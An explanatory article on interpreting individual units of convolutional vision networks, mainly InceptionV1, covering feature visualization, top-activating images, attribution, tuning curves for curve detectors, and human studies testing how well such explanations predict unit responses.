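# Understanding vision networks from their individual units: what each responds to and what it contributes to others

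## Convolutional networks, their units and the case for studying them one at a time

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a set of scores, one for each category in its training data. The image passes through a stack of layers, each made of small detectors that scan the previous layer's output. Engineers choose how many detectors there are and which ones connect. Training then adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores match the labels on a large collection of photographs. Engineers don't specify what each detector should respond to, such as an edge or an eye, so when training ends, nobody knows what most of them respond to.

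These detectors are the network's units, which many authors call neurons. One research programme tries to understand a network by studying its units one at a time. For each unit, researchers find what makes it active, read from the weights how the network builds it, and measure what it passes on. They hope that enough of these accounts will add up to an account of the whole network, but whether they can is still an open question.

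### What a unit computes

A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a small window of the previous layer, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. For unit $j$ at position $p$:

$$z_j(p) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d), \qquad a_j(p) = \max(0,\, z_j(p))$$

Here $p$ is a position on a grid laid over the image, and $i$ runs over the units of the previous layer (in the first layer, over the image's three colour channels). The offset $d$ runs over the positions in the window, nine of them for a 3×3 window. $a_i(p+d)$ is the activation of unit $i$ at offset $d$ from $p$, $W_{ij}(d)$ is the weight that unit $j$ applies to that activation, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The sum $z_j(p)$ is unit $j$'s pre-activation at $p$, and $a_j(p)$ is its activation there.

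In a toy example, such a sum can detect edges where brightness rises from left to right. The unit's only input is the brightness along a row of pixels, with a weight of −1 on the left neighbour, 0 on the pixel itself and +1 on the right neighbour, and a bias of −0.1. Where brightness rises from 0.2 on the left to 0.9 on the right, the pre-activation is −0.2 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.6, and so is the activation. With the two sides swapped, the pre-activation is −0.8 and the activation is 0. Uniform grey gives a pre-activation of −0.1, so the activation is again 0.

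The cut at zero, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), makes it useful to stack layers. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without the cut, twenty layers could compute nothing that one layer couldn't.

A unit applies the same weights at every position, so it produces a map of activations for each image. Some layers move the window two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the map. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position. Receptive fields grow with depth because each layer's window covers several windows of the layer before.

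In the first layer the inputs are colours, so the weights can be viewed directly as a small picture. In deeper layers, a weight of 0.3 from unit 17 can't be interpreted without knowing what unit 17 responds to. Reverse engineering a network therefore has two steps, as Olah argued in the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*: understanding the units correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them.

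### InceptionV1

Most of this work concerns a single network, InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Inception design and the network itself, then called GoogLeNet, which was entered in that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the competition used 1,000 of its categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The designers wanted accuracy with little computation, and the paper describes no attempt to make the units easy to interpret.

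The network's twelve main layers are listed here in order, under the names that interpretability researchers use. Szegedy and colleagues published the sizes, and the receptive fields are calculated from the filter sizes and strides.

| Layer | Grid of positions | Units | Widest receptive field, in pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 |
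| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | wider than the 224-pixel image |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | wider than the image |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | wider than the image |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | wider than the image |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | wider than the image |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | wider than the image |

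After mixed5b the network averages each unit's activation over the grid and takes one last weighted sum for each of the 1,000 categories.

The "mixed" layers are named for their four branches, which are sets of units that process the same input in parallel. One branch uses 1×1 windows, one 3×3 and one 5×5. The fourth first takes the largest activation in each small neighbourhood (max pooling) and then applies 1×1 windows. The layer's output consists of the units from all four branches, so mixed3b has 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 units.

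Large windows need many weights, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a bottleneck, a small set of 1×1 units that reduces the previous layer to fewer channels. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch has 96 units and the layer before it has 256. Connecting them directly would take 96 × 256 × 25 = 614,400 weights. Connecting them through 32 bottleneck units takes 84,992, about a seventh as many.

The saving makes the weights harder to read, since a unit in these branches has no direct weight to the previous main layer. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the research programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) multiply the two sets of weights and treat the product as one, noting that this ignores a ReLU in between.

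Distill, the online journal that published the essay, puts the total number of units at "around 10,000", which is large but within reach of a group effort. The twelve layers in the table sum to 5,808. Adding the 1,472 bottleneck units and the 1,000 category outputs brings the total to 8,280, so Distill's figure is either rounded up generously or includes parts of the network that the table leaves out. The difference matters a little because any claim about the share of the network that researchers understand depends on the total used.

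### What drives a unit, and what the unit does

We can study any unit by finding out which images drive it and how its activation affects later units. Its input sensitivity is how its activation changes as the image changes, and its contribution is how much that activation changes a downstream unit or the network's output.

What a unit responds to depends on its incoming weights and everything upstream of them, while what it contributes depends on its outgoing weights and whatever else arrives at the same destination. If we set all the outgoing weights of a curve-detecting unit to zero, the same images still activate it, but it contributes nothing. If we instead rewire its inputs so that it responds to fur, leaving its outgoing weights alone, different images activate it, but each point of activation still adds the same amount to the pre-activations of the next layer.

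Even a unit's outgoing weights alone don't determine its contribution. If a later unit has a pre-activation of −3, an extra 2 from upstream leaves its activation at zero. On another image, where the later unit's pre-activation is +1, the same 2 raises its activation by 2.

Training shapes both sets of weights at once, so one would expect the two properties to correspond. They often do, but an early experiment shows how they can differ. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across test photographs. At each position they recorded the total activation of the unit that had responded most strongly in the fifth layer, and the probability that the network gave to the correct category. Covering the dog's face in a picture of a pomeranian lowered both. In a picture of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the bodywork, while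 the classification depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several people and a dog, the strongest unit responded to the human faces, while the classification depended on the dog.

The experiment used three chosen pictures and did not remove the unit to see what would change, so it does not measure the unit's contribution directly. It does demonstrate that a unit's high activity does not by itself show that the unit is why the network gave its answer.

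The inference also fails in the other direction. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a study of typical combinations of activations in InceptionV1, found a cluster in mixed4d that supports the category "fireboat" but is driven by windows. The cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly. Someone who knew only its effect on the fireboat score would probably have guessed that boats drove it.

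### From single cells to circuits

Studying a visual system one element at a time comes from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, lowered fine electrodes into the brains of anaesthetised cats, shone patterns of light on a screen and noted which patterns changed a cell's firing. They classed 233 of their 303 cells as "simple". A simple cell has regions where light excites it and regions where light inhibits it, and a map of those regions roughly predicts its response to any shape. The weights of a first-layer convolutional unit are close to such a map. Turning a slit of light by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced a cell's response greatly or abolished it.

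The other 70 cells were "complex", and maps made with small spots of light did not predict their responses. Experimenters can find responses only to the stimuli they think of showing. One complex cell did not respond to round spots at all, and the two men found its stimulus, a thin horizontal slit, only by trying many shapes. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes a similar moment in 1958, when a cell that had not responded for hours suddenly fired as they slid a new stimulus into their instrument.

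In an artificial network, an experimenter can compute how each pixel affects a unit instead of guessing. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) treated the search for a unit's best stimulus as an optimization problem. They started with random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the unit's activation, a method they named activation maximization. To their surprise, most random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. Their networks were small, though, with three hidden layers trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images.

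Zeiler and Fergus objected that optimizing an image to activate a unit requires careful initialization and doesn't show how far a stimulus can vary before the unit stops responding. Instead, they took the nine real images that activated a unit most and projected each activation back to the pixels that produced it. In their eight-layer network they saw corners in layer 2, textures in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in layer 5. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) returned to optimization, added constraints that made the images more recognizable, and provided a tool for applying it to every layer.

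All of this concerns what drives a unit. Hubel and Wiesel had conceded that recording from single cells "fails to deal with" the relationship of one cell to its neighbours, and most of the early work on networks had the same gap. In March 2020 a team at OpenAI set out to fill it with the Circuits thread, a series of short articles and commentary in Distill. The team proposed to go through InceptionV1 unit by unit and connection by connection. In January 2021 the thread added *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which described a family of units that compare fine detail on one side with coarse detail on the other, a feature that few people would have thought to look for. Distill labelled the thread as early-stage exploratory research. In his 2020 talk Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's units "quite well", which is the team's judgement of its own work.

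### Three speculative claims

In 1839 the biologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology. The other, that cells form freely in the way crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues think that he was right to state all three, and they open the thread with three claims of their own, which they call "deliberately speculative":

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in one layer. Often a single unit will do.
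2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them, often fewer than a dozen features.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is the universality claim.

They add that researchers can study features and circuits rigorously. They intend the claims partly as advice about how to look at a network and partly as statements about what is in it.

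The claim about features was the most disputed. Some researchers considered it nearly obvious that units are meaningful. Others held that networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns, and that people were mistaken in thinking some units detect objects. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the thread, explains that the dispute matters because a network could be completely reverse engineered if all its units and connections were meaningful. It acknowledges that not every unit is. Some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason the claim is stated in terms of directions.

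Later work supports that wording. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found additional curve detectors in combinations of units, which had been missed when units were examined singly. But this also weakens the case for studying units one at a time. If the real features are directions, a single unit is a convenient place to start but has no special status. The activation atlas study had already made a similar point with the analogy that the 26 letters are a basis for English, but we learn more about what English can express by looking at its words.

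The essay offers little evidence for universality and calls what it has anecdotal. That evidence is a couple of low-level families, including curve detectors, that appeared in several well-known networks. The programme could continue without universality, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few networks that matter to society and hope those networks stop changing every year.

Although the goal is to understand the whole network, Olah and colleagues start with circuits of a dozen features because, they argue, it is very hard to say anything about a whole network that is both interesting and reliably true. Claims about a small circuit are "very much falsifiable". Anyone who claims to understand the circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights, and if the circuit is small enough, they can work out the prediction mathematically.

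This is a good argument for the arithmetic of a circuit but a weaker one for the labels, because "dog head detector" is not a mathematical statement, and an edit can have the predicted effect even when the label is slightly wrong. The authors accept that claims about circuits are much smaller in scope than claims about a model's behaviour. They expect that the large claims will break down into small ones with enough effort, but they have not shown this.

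Much other work on interpreting vision networks starts from the output. A heat map marks the regions of one image that most affect the network's final answer, and the grey-square experiment of Zeiler and Fergus produces such a map. For the pomeranian, it marks the face. If the square covers the face but not the ball, the network's answer becomes "tennis ball". The map is easy to make and concerns the output, which is what a user cares about, but it doesn't show what the network detects in the marked region. That might be an arrangement of eyes and snout, or just a kind of fur that occurs on dogs' heads. Deciding between these requires looking at the units and their weights, and the finding should then hold for other images as well. But an account of one unit, however good, cannot by itself explain why the network called this particular photograph a pomeranian.

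## Measuring what a single unit responds to

Researchers have four main ways to find out what a unit responds to. They can construct an image that activates it strongly, collect real photographs that activate it, trace one activation back to the units of the previous layer, or draw test patterns and vary one property at a time. These methods fail in different ways, so careful researchers apply several to the same unit.

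Curve detectors respond to a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation. Gorton describes them as likely the best characterised units in InceptionV1. The Circuits team studied ten of them in mixed3b in a 2020 article, but used only one, unit 379, for the experiments that took a lot of manual work.

### Feature visualization

Feature visualization is the current name for activation maximization. It maximizes

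$$A_j(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

over images $x$. Here $A_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$, either at one position or summed over all positions. $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Calculus supplies the gradient of this quantity, which has one entry for each pixel value and gives the rate at which the total would rise if that value rose. Gradient ascent starts from random noise, moves all the pixels a little in the direction of the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

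$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big(A_j(x) - \lambda R(x)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take the toy edge detector with weights of −1, 0 and +1. The gradient of its pre-activation is −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right, so every step darkens the left and brightens the right, and the search ends at the sharpest edge that the range of pixel values allows.

Without a penalty, the same procedure mostly produces noise in a deep network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that some of what the unit detects appears after enough steps, but fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in photographs dominate the image. They don't fully understand why, but one cause seems to be the layers that move their window two positions at a time or pool neighbouring values, because these leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

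Researchers therefore use regularization, which restricts the images that the search can reach. They can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, but this discourages real edges along with the noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied more on transforming the image. Before each of their 2,560 steps, they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. This suppresses patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the network's grid. They also represented the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, with the scales set so that fine detail builds up more slowly. The strongest form of regularization searches only among images that a second model, trained on photographs, can generate. The results look the most realistic, but it is hard to know which parts come from the unit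 and which from the second model.

A clean image can still mislead, because it shows only one kind of stimulus and the unit may respond to several. For unit 143 of mixed4a, a single optimized image contains two eyes and some downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

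To get such a set, *Feature Visualization* optimizes several images at once and adds a diversity term to the objective:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a \rVert\, \lVert G_b \rVert}$$

For image $a$, the table $G_a$ lists, for each pair of units in a layer, the product of their activations summed over all positions, so it shows which units are active in the same places. The fraction equals 1 when two images have proportional tables and is smaller when they differ, so maximizing $C$ makes the images more different. It can also add features unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

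Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had found the same problem with the output unit for "grocery store", which must respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront. An ordinary search mixes the two into one incoherent picture. They started their searches from different kinds of real photographs, with only limited success.

Every optimized image for unit 379 shows a curve, even with a diversity term. The curves have contrasting colours on their two sides, and small lines run perpendicular to them.

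Units become harder to interpret in later layers. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* shows images for units from mixed3a to mixed5b, which progress from local textures to parts of objects and finally, in mixed5b, to "mostly nonsensical collages". By mixed4d, some units respond to several unrelated things, and the appendix recommends checking them against real images.

A more basic limitation is that knowing where a function peaks tells us little about the rest of it. Suppose two units respond most strongly to the same curve. One responds at half strength to a flatter curve, while the other doesn't respond to the flatter curve but responds at nine-tenths strength to a patch of fur. Optimization would produce the same image for both. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that even if we know exactly which images give a unit its highest and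 lowest activations, and what those activations are, no method of predicting its response to other images is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations. The theorem covers neural networks in general, so it describes the worst case. Trained units may be much more predictable, but an optimized image can't establish that they are.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested InceptionV1 itself. They made optimized images for the output categories and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs from different categories score 0 and two from the same category score 1. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored close to 0. An optimized image of a cat raises the "cat" score through largely different units from those that a photograph of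 a cat activates. The test covered only output units. Curve detectors in mixed3b have fewer layers below them, so the finding applies less directly to them. Geirhos and colleagues also note that people often struggle to make sense of optimized images, and they recommend using them to explore rather than to confirm.

### Dataset examples

One way to check what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large set of photographs and look at those that activate the unit most. Researchers commonly look at the top nine. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that these may show only one of several kinds of image to which the unit responds. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a method for labelling units automatically. Its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. Part of the reason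 the labels fit less well further down the ranking is that a photograph collection has a limited number of examples of any one object.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much a unit's weaker activations affect the answers of ResNet-50, another network trained on ImageNet. They set each unit's activation to zero, one unit at a time, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. They then added up these changes, starting with the images that had activated the unit most.

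| Images included, highest activation first | Average share of a unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top images have more effect than average ones, especially in later layers, but they account for very little of the total effect. Lower-ranked images can also show different things. One late unit in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, but someone looking only at its top nine images would miss the dogs.

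One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. Gorton divides the interval between zero and a unit's highest activation into ten equal parts and picks images at random from each. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to thresholds more generally in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Strong activations are rare, so most images above a threshold are only just above it, and a small change to the threshold can replace many of the examples. They propose weighting every image by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, where $s(x)$ is its activation and $\beta$ sets how much more strong activations count. In a two-dimensional toy problem, this made the selection more stable.

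The Circuits team sampled images across unit 379's range, from its most negative pre-activations to its strongest activations. Its average pre-activation on ImageNet is about −200, and it is active in only 11% of cases. The photographs that activate it most contain curves like the one in the optimized image. Weak activations come from imperfect curves, such as those that are too flat or slightly turned. Most images with values near zero contain straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's best orientation, so a curve facing the wrong way lowers the pre-activation more than the absence of a curve does.

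People looking through many images can easily find the pattern they expect. To guard against this, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The images came in equal numbers from activation bins 100 wide, and he put each into one of four groups: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, or opposing curve (one more than 45 degrees off). The groups separated cleanly when the team compared his labels with the activations. However, he was the only labeller, and he knew what the team expected to find.

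Sampling equal numbers of images from each activation bin overstates how often unit 379's activity indicates a curve, because the high bins are almost empty in the full dataset. The unit is usually inactive, and when it does activate, it is usually responding weakly to an image without a clear curve. The strong activations that match curves so well are too rare to be visible on a plot of how often each activation value occurs, so unit 379 looks like a poor curve detector if every case counts equally.

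But a simple count gives an activation of 5 the same importance as one of 500, even though the next layer receives a hundred times as much from the larger one. The team therefore multiplied each activation value by its probability, a measure called contribution to expected value:

$$E[a] = \sum_a a\,P(a), \qquad \text{share of value } a = \frac{a\,P(a)}{E[a]}$$

Suppose that out of 100 cases a unit is inactive in 89, has an activation of 100 in ten, and has an activation of 1,000 in one. The ten weaker cases add 100 × 0.10 = 10 to the average activation and the strongest adds 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so one of the eleven active cases supplies half of the average.

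The positive activations of unit 379 roughly follow an exponential distribution. If they followed it exactly, activations above three times the mean would make up 5% of active cases but contribute 20% of the expected value. Curves and imperfect curves contribute 55% of the expected value for unit 379. The team considers share of expected value a conservative measure, because some later operations, such as max pooling, pass on only the largest value in a neighbourhood, which gives strong activations even more influence.

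### Attribution to the previous layer

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks. Someone who looked only at photographs could conclude that the unit detects clocks, since an activation is a single number for a whole image patch and doesn't show which part of the patch produced it.

Attribution divides a unit's pre-activation among the units of the previous layer. The pre-activation is a sum of weighted activations plus a bias, so each upstream unit contributes its weight times its activation, $W_{ij}(d)\,a_i(p+d)$. Suppose three upstream units have activations of 2, 5 and 1, with weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 3, and the bias is −1. Their contributions are 1, −1 and 3, and the pre-activation is 2. The second unit lowers the pre-activation even though it is the most active, and the third raises it the most with an activation of only 1.

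This method is uncontroversial across one layer, though researchers disagree about how to do attribution across many. Curve detectors complicate it slightly because most of those in mixed3b belong to its 5×5 branch, where the division is exact only back to the bottleneck.

One activation of a 5×5 unit breaks down into 6,400 parts, one for each of the 256 units in mixed3a at each of the 25 positions in the window. To make these parts readable, the team used feature visualization again, optimizing an image to activate the upstream units in proportion to the size of their parts. They took absolute values, so the image includes what lowered the activation as well as what raised it.

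The pictures for photographs that strongly activate unit 379 showed curves, which is evidence against the clock hypothesis. They also showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages and no longer trusted himself to spot subtle curves. The team suggests that unit 379 detects curves better than a person does in these cases.

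That may be right, but we can't tell from the optimized pictures. Olah and colleagues explain that the curve detectors in mixed3b get their main inputs from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. If a patch of texture activated one of those earlier detectors, the optimized picture would still show a curve, because a curve activates that detector most strongly.

### Synthetic stimuli and tuning curves

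ImageNet contains nearly every imaginable curve, but none comes with a label for its orientation or radius. Experimenters who draw their own stimuli know these properties exactly. Neuroscientists have long worked this way, often with gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches), uses the standard formula, given here in a simplified form for a patch centred at the origin:

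$$G(x,y) = c\; e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\, \cos\big(2\pi f\,(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) + \phi\big)$$

The angle $\theta$ turns the stripes, $f$ sets how closely they are packed, $\phi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma$ and $c$ set the patch's size and contrast. An experimenter can change $\theta$ alone, which no set of photographs allows.

A tuning curve plots the response against one such property. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) explains that neuroscientists take a flat curve to mean that the cell is invariant to the property, and a peak to mean that it is selective for a particular value.

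To test curve detectors, the Circuits team drew arcs of varying orientation and radius. The best of these simple drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The strong responses form a triangle when plotted against orientation and radius, because a tight arc turns through many orientations and so activates a unit over a wider range of angles than a nearly straight one does. The units also respond partially to straight edges, which are arcs of infinite radius.

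This raised the possibility that the units respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The team tested this by drawing sharp angles. These activated the units when one side lined up with the edge of the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to the curve's shape. When the team rounded off the corner in steps, the maximum response rose with every step, so roundness matters as well as orientation.

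Drawn stimuli can also miss what a unit responds to, as Hubel and Wiesel's spots of light did. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024), a study of cells in the visual cortex, warns that traditional artificial stimuli yield a tuning curve but rarely include the stimulus a cell responds to most. Drawn curves likewise made unit 406 of mixed4a look like a detector of upward curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explains all three responses.

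The team also made tuning curves from real images by taking photographs that activated one curve detector, rotating them in steps and recording the responses of all ten units. Each unit's response peaked at its own preferred orientation and fell smoothly on either side, and as one unit's response faded, the next unit became active. A radial version of the plot shows orientation as the angle around a circle and response as the distance from the centre, so a whole family fits in one figure. These plots show that curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not.

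### Four claims about curve detectors

People who disagree about whether a unit "detects curves" may have different claims in mind. The Circuits team distinguishes four such claims, which it calls causality, generality, purity and family.

Causality is the claim that curves themselves activate the units, rather than something that often accompanies curves. Feature visualization and attribution support this claim. Feature visualization optimizes an image to activate a unit, so everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. If the result is a curve, curves are enough to activate the unit. Attribution extends this analysis to photographs.

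By the same reasoning, the small perpendicular lines in those images also raise the activation, so "curve detector" is a slightly simplified description of what drives these units. The team calls this response to perpendicular lines combing and finds it in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on places instead of objects. One proposed explanation is that real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around the rim of a clock. Another is that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. The cause remains unsettled.

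Generality is the claim that the units respond to many kinds of curves. Olah and colleagues put the typical radius at around 60 pixels. A full circle of that size is about 120 pixels across, wider than the 91-pixel receptive field of mixed3b, so the units always respond to arcs. They respond to a wide range of radii. The evidence comes mainly from drawn curves, whose brightness and colour made little difference to the response. This is consistent with the contrasting colours in the optimized images if the units need the two sides of a curve to differ in colour, but the particular colours matter little.

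In the same drawings, barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius within the triangle of strong responses moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team calls the units "fragile and non-robust" and expects that changing individual pixels would reveal even greater sensitivity. Some methods of making tuning curves would hide this. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applies radial tuning curves to transformers, plots the highest response among all images with the same angle, so a sharp drop at one curvature does not show. The units respond to a wide range of curves, but they may not respond equally to two curves that look the same.

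Purity is the claim that the units have no meaningful secondary function. The evidence for it comes from the hand labels, from attribution, and from the diversity term, which produced only curves. But 45% of expected value came from images that Cammarata did not label as curves or imperfect curves. The team explains this by labelling errors and by noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. Both explanations are plausible, but the main evidence for labelling errors is the faint curves revealed by attribution, and that evidence is open to the doubt about upstream units described above. Olah and colleagues make a weaker claim, that any other stimuli that activate the units are either rare or activate them weakly. They also cite the weights, which show no obvious second cause of activation. Curve detectors that the team later built by hand in *Curve Circuits* (2021) respond to drawn curves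 much as the originals do.

The team regards the responses to straight edges and angles as by-products of the way the network detects curves. But if a later unit used those weak responses to find edges, they would serve a second function. Studying what activates unit 379 cannot rule this out, because it does not show how later layers use the unit's output.

The family claim is that the ten units together cover all orientations. The more interesting part of this claim is that the units are rotated versions of one another, which the joint tuning curves show. The coverage is less complete, as the radial plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Units that respond to two orientations partly fill these gaps, and so do the additional detectors that Gorton found.

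Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, interpret the whole family of curve detectors differently in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). They trained a model to describe activations using small groups of directions, and a single group responded to curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the group's output traced a closed loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the output's variance. The wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for its 180-degree rotation, which they think explains why some curve detectors respond to both.

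On this interpretation, the ten units measure a single continuous quantity at ten different angles. The tuning curve of unit 379 is still correct, but it describes only one part of a feature that spans all ten units.

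## How well these measurements predict a unit's behaviour

An explanation of a unit should predict how the unit will respond to images that were not used to make the explanation. If unit 379 detects curves at a certain orientation, someone who knows this should be able to predict whether a new photograph will activate the unit. From 2020 onwards, a research group in Tübingen tested how well people can make such predictions, using methods from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception.

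### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people eighteen reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, nine that gave the unit very high values and nine that gave it very low ones. An image's value was the unit's pre-activation, averaged over all positions. The references were either photographs or optimized images. Two new photographs appeared between the two groups, one from near the top of the unit's range and one from the very bottom, and the person had to pick the one from near the top.

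Someone who guesses is right half the time, so an explanation that teaches people nothing should score 50%. Suppose a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to knowing the answer 60% of the time. A perfect score means that people can always tell the top of the unit's range from the bottom, which is less than it sounds. Someone who thinks that a unit detects dogs' heads and someone who thinks that it detects fur could both score 100%, because photographs from the top would usually contain both and photographs from the bottom would contain neither.

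Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with optimized images. Corrected for guessing, this means they knew the answer 84% and 64% of the time. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. The researchers had included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than optimized images. People were also more confident with photographs and, when they were right, answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

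A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for an optimized image. With nine images from each end of the activation range, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for optimized images. The 13 laypeople did about as well as the experts. In the first experiment, units that the researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret scored only slightly higher than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Published visualizations therefore don't seem to make the rest of the network look much easier to interpret than it is, at least on this task.

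Photographs may have had an advantage because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the goal is to explain how units behave on natural images, which seems right. A bigger limitation is that they made the task as easy as they could. The correct photograph usually ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000. For unit 379, the choice would often be between a photograph full of matching curves and one full of curves facing the wrong way.

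### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Unlike photographs, optimized images are supposed to show only what raises a unit's activation. Someone who has seen only photographs may be unable to tell whether the unit responds to a dog's eye or to the whole face.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people gain this causal knowledge. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each with a flat colour. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, with units from nine layers of InceptionV1.

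Workers who saw no references were right 60% of the time. Common sense could get them that far, since covering the main object tends to matter more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy with the main object least hidden scored 63%. Optimized images raised accuracy to 67%, and photographs did about equally well, whether intact or blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers.

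Seven points is a small gain over no explanation. The test is coarse, though, because a square that covers a dog's eye also covers a good part of the face, so knowing whether the unit responds to the eye or the face helps people little. In some photographs the two squares also had nearly the same effect, and accuracy tended to be higher where the effects differed more. The experiment is good evidence against a large advantage for optimized images, but a more sensitive test might find a small one.

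### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the two-photograph task to nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) to 89 million, and some had trained on about a million images, others on 400 million. There was reason to expect scale to help, because a larger network has more units and could give each feature its own unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people.

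The researchers picked 84 random units from each network and collected 30 answers per unit. With photographs as references, all nine networks scored around 80%. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs did slightly worse, but the differences were small, so InceptionV1 is not a special case by this measure. Photographs gave higher scores than optimized images in every network where the researchers tried both. They did not test optimized images on vision transformers because they found no sound way to make them.

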